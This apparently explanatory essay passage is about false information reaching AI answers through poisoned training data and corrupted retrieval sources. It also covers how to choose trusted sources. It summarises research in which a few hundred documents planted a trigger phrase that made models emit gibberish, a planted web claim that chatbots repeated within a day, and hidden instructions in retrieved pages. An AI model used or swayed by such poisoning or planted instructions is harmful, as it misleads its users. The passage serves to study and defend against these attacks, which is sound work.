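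Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to the same review, about 81% of the content it flagged was harmful. Such a check could work equally well on false claims from retrieved documents, since it examines only the answer. But it can only catch errors that contradict something in the database.

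The number of corrupted documents in a training corpus may be a better measure of risk than their percentage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a few corrupted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to poison the models at every size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

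These documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, not to repeat a false fact, and no clean document contained that phrase to counteract the training. A false date for the AI Act would compete with every page that gives the right one. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when claims conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each appears. Planting a false fact therefore probably takes more documents when there is more true text on the subject, and it could take few for an obscure one.

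Corrupting a retrieval source takes much less time. Thomas Germain's made-up hot-dog title appeared in chatbot answers within a day, although Futurism reports that Claude did not repeat it. Einarsson and colleagues describe a far larger case, in which a Kremlin-linked network of websites published millions of articles a year that few people read, apparently for machines to find. In a 2025 NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses tested.

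Follow-up research by Alyukov and colleagues attributes such citations mainly to "data voids", narrow questions on which reliable coverage is scarce. Germain's contest was a clear example, since no honest writer had any reason to discuss it. If data voids are the main cause, publishing reliable pages on neglected questions may help more than looking for bad ones. This is harder in a language such as Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers and little trustworthy text on many subjects.

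Retrieved pages can misinform a model, and they can also contain hidden instructions that change how it behaves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes such instructions as often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data for retrieval tools in use.

| | Corrupted training text | Corrupted retrieval source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases the model | Can affect answers within a day |
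| Persistence | Lasts for the life of the model unless further training weakens it | Lasts until someone removes, blocks or outranks the page and its copies |
| Detectability | Low: ordinary benchmarks can miss it, and answers carry no link to it | Higher: anyone can inspect a cited page, though many readers will not |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model or a model built from it, even without a search | Any system that searches the page, but only when a question brings it up |

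There is little evidence on how long the effects of bad training data persist. When Souly and colleagues trained some corrupted models further on clean text, the unwanted behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the corrupted documents. They tested a phrase that made the model switch languages, and a false fact might fade at a different rate.

Open web search is the easiest of these targets to corrupt, because anybody can publish a page. A curated corpus is much harder to corrupt from outside, since a false document has to get past an editor. But an editor who makes a mistake or abuses the position can do just as much damage as an outsider.

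### Who decides which sources count?

Restricting a system to approved sources gives power to whoever approves them. Einarsson and colleagues think this power is awkward for a public body to hold and could limit what people can find out. They add that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and that it isn't obvious that an AI company should decide. In their trial, the list of trusted sites came from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project built by a single doctoral student. The system cited that site more than any other, and reviewers flagged about a tenth of those citations.

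A list can also exclude correct information. Reviewers flagged Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was for an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes separately from its news. Blocking the whole site would have removed its reporting as well. A list can also leave out small specialist and local publishers if approval depends on being well known. Leaseurope's short notice has the AI Act's new date, but few people outside the leasing trade would think to list a trade federation.

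However, leaving the web unrestricted does not make the selection of sources neutral. Einarsson and colleagues used a national survey to compare the audiences of the Icelandic news outlets that the web version cited with the general population. In the main trial, 57% of the citations they could match to the survey went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, a lean that nobody had chosen or would have had to defend. When they reran the questions with and without the list of trusted sites, the lean disappeared in both cases.

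Developers exercise the same power when they select training data. The DCLM filter, for example, discarded nine tenths of its pool. Users cannot reverse that decision, but a retrieval system can at least show its sources and let people change them.

The mildest remedy Einarsson and colleagues discuss is disclosure, where a service shows which sources it used and why. Technical standards such as Content Credentials can record where material came from, but not whether it is true. Disclosure leaves readers to judge the sources themselves, though they have never been very good at assessing websites and no longer see the ranked list of links that a search engine once gave them.

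Another remedy is to let users choose which sites a search can use. That keeps the choice away from both the company and the state, but few mainstream systems offer it. Some people would probably choose only outlets they already agree with, and others would not know which specialist sources to add.

Published criteria would make an institution's choices easier to challenge, because an excluded publisher could argue that it meets them. Criteria can also apply to single pages, which would keep Vísir's reporting while excluding unsupported opinion. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that a language model could check each cited page against the criteria before the answer appears, though this would require extra computation for every question. An independent body could also label sources, so that the institution giving the answers does not judge its own evidence.

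Einarsson and colleagues have not yet tested how any of these remedies affects the people who use the service. They also point out that an answer can cite only acceptable pages and still give only one side of a dispute, and they propose that reviewers judge the balance of the whole answer separately.
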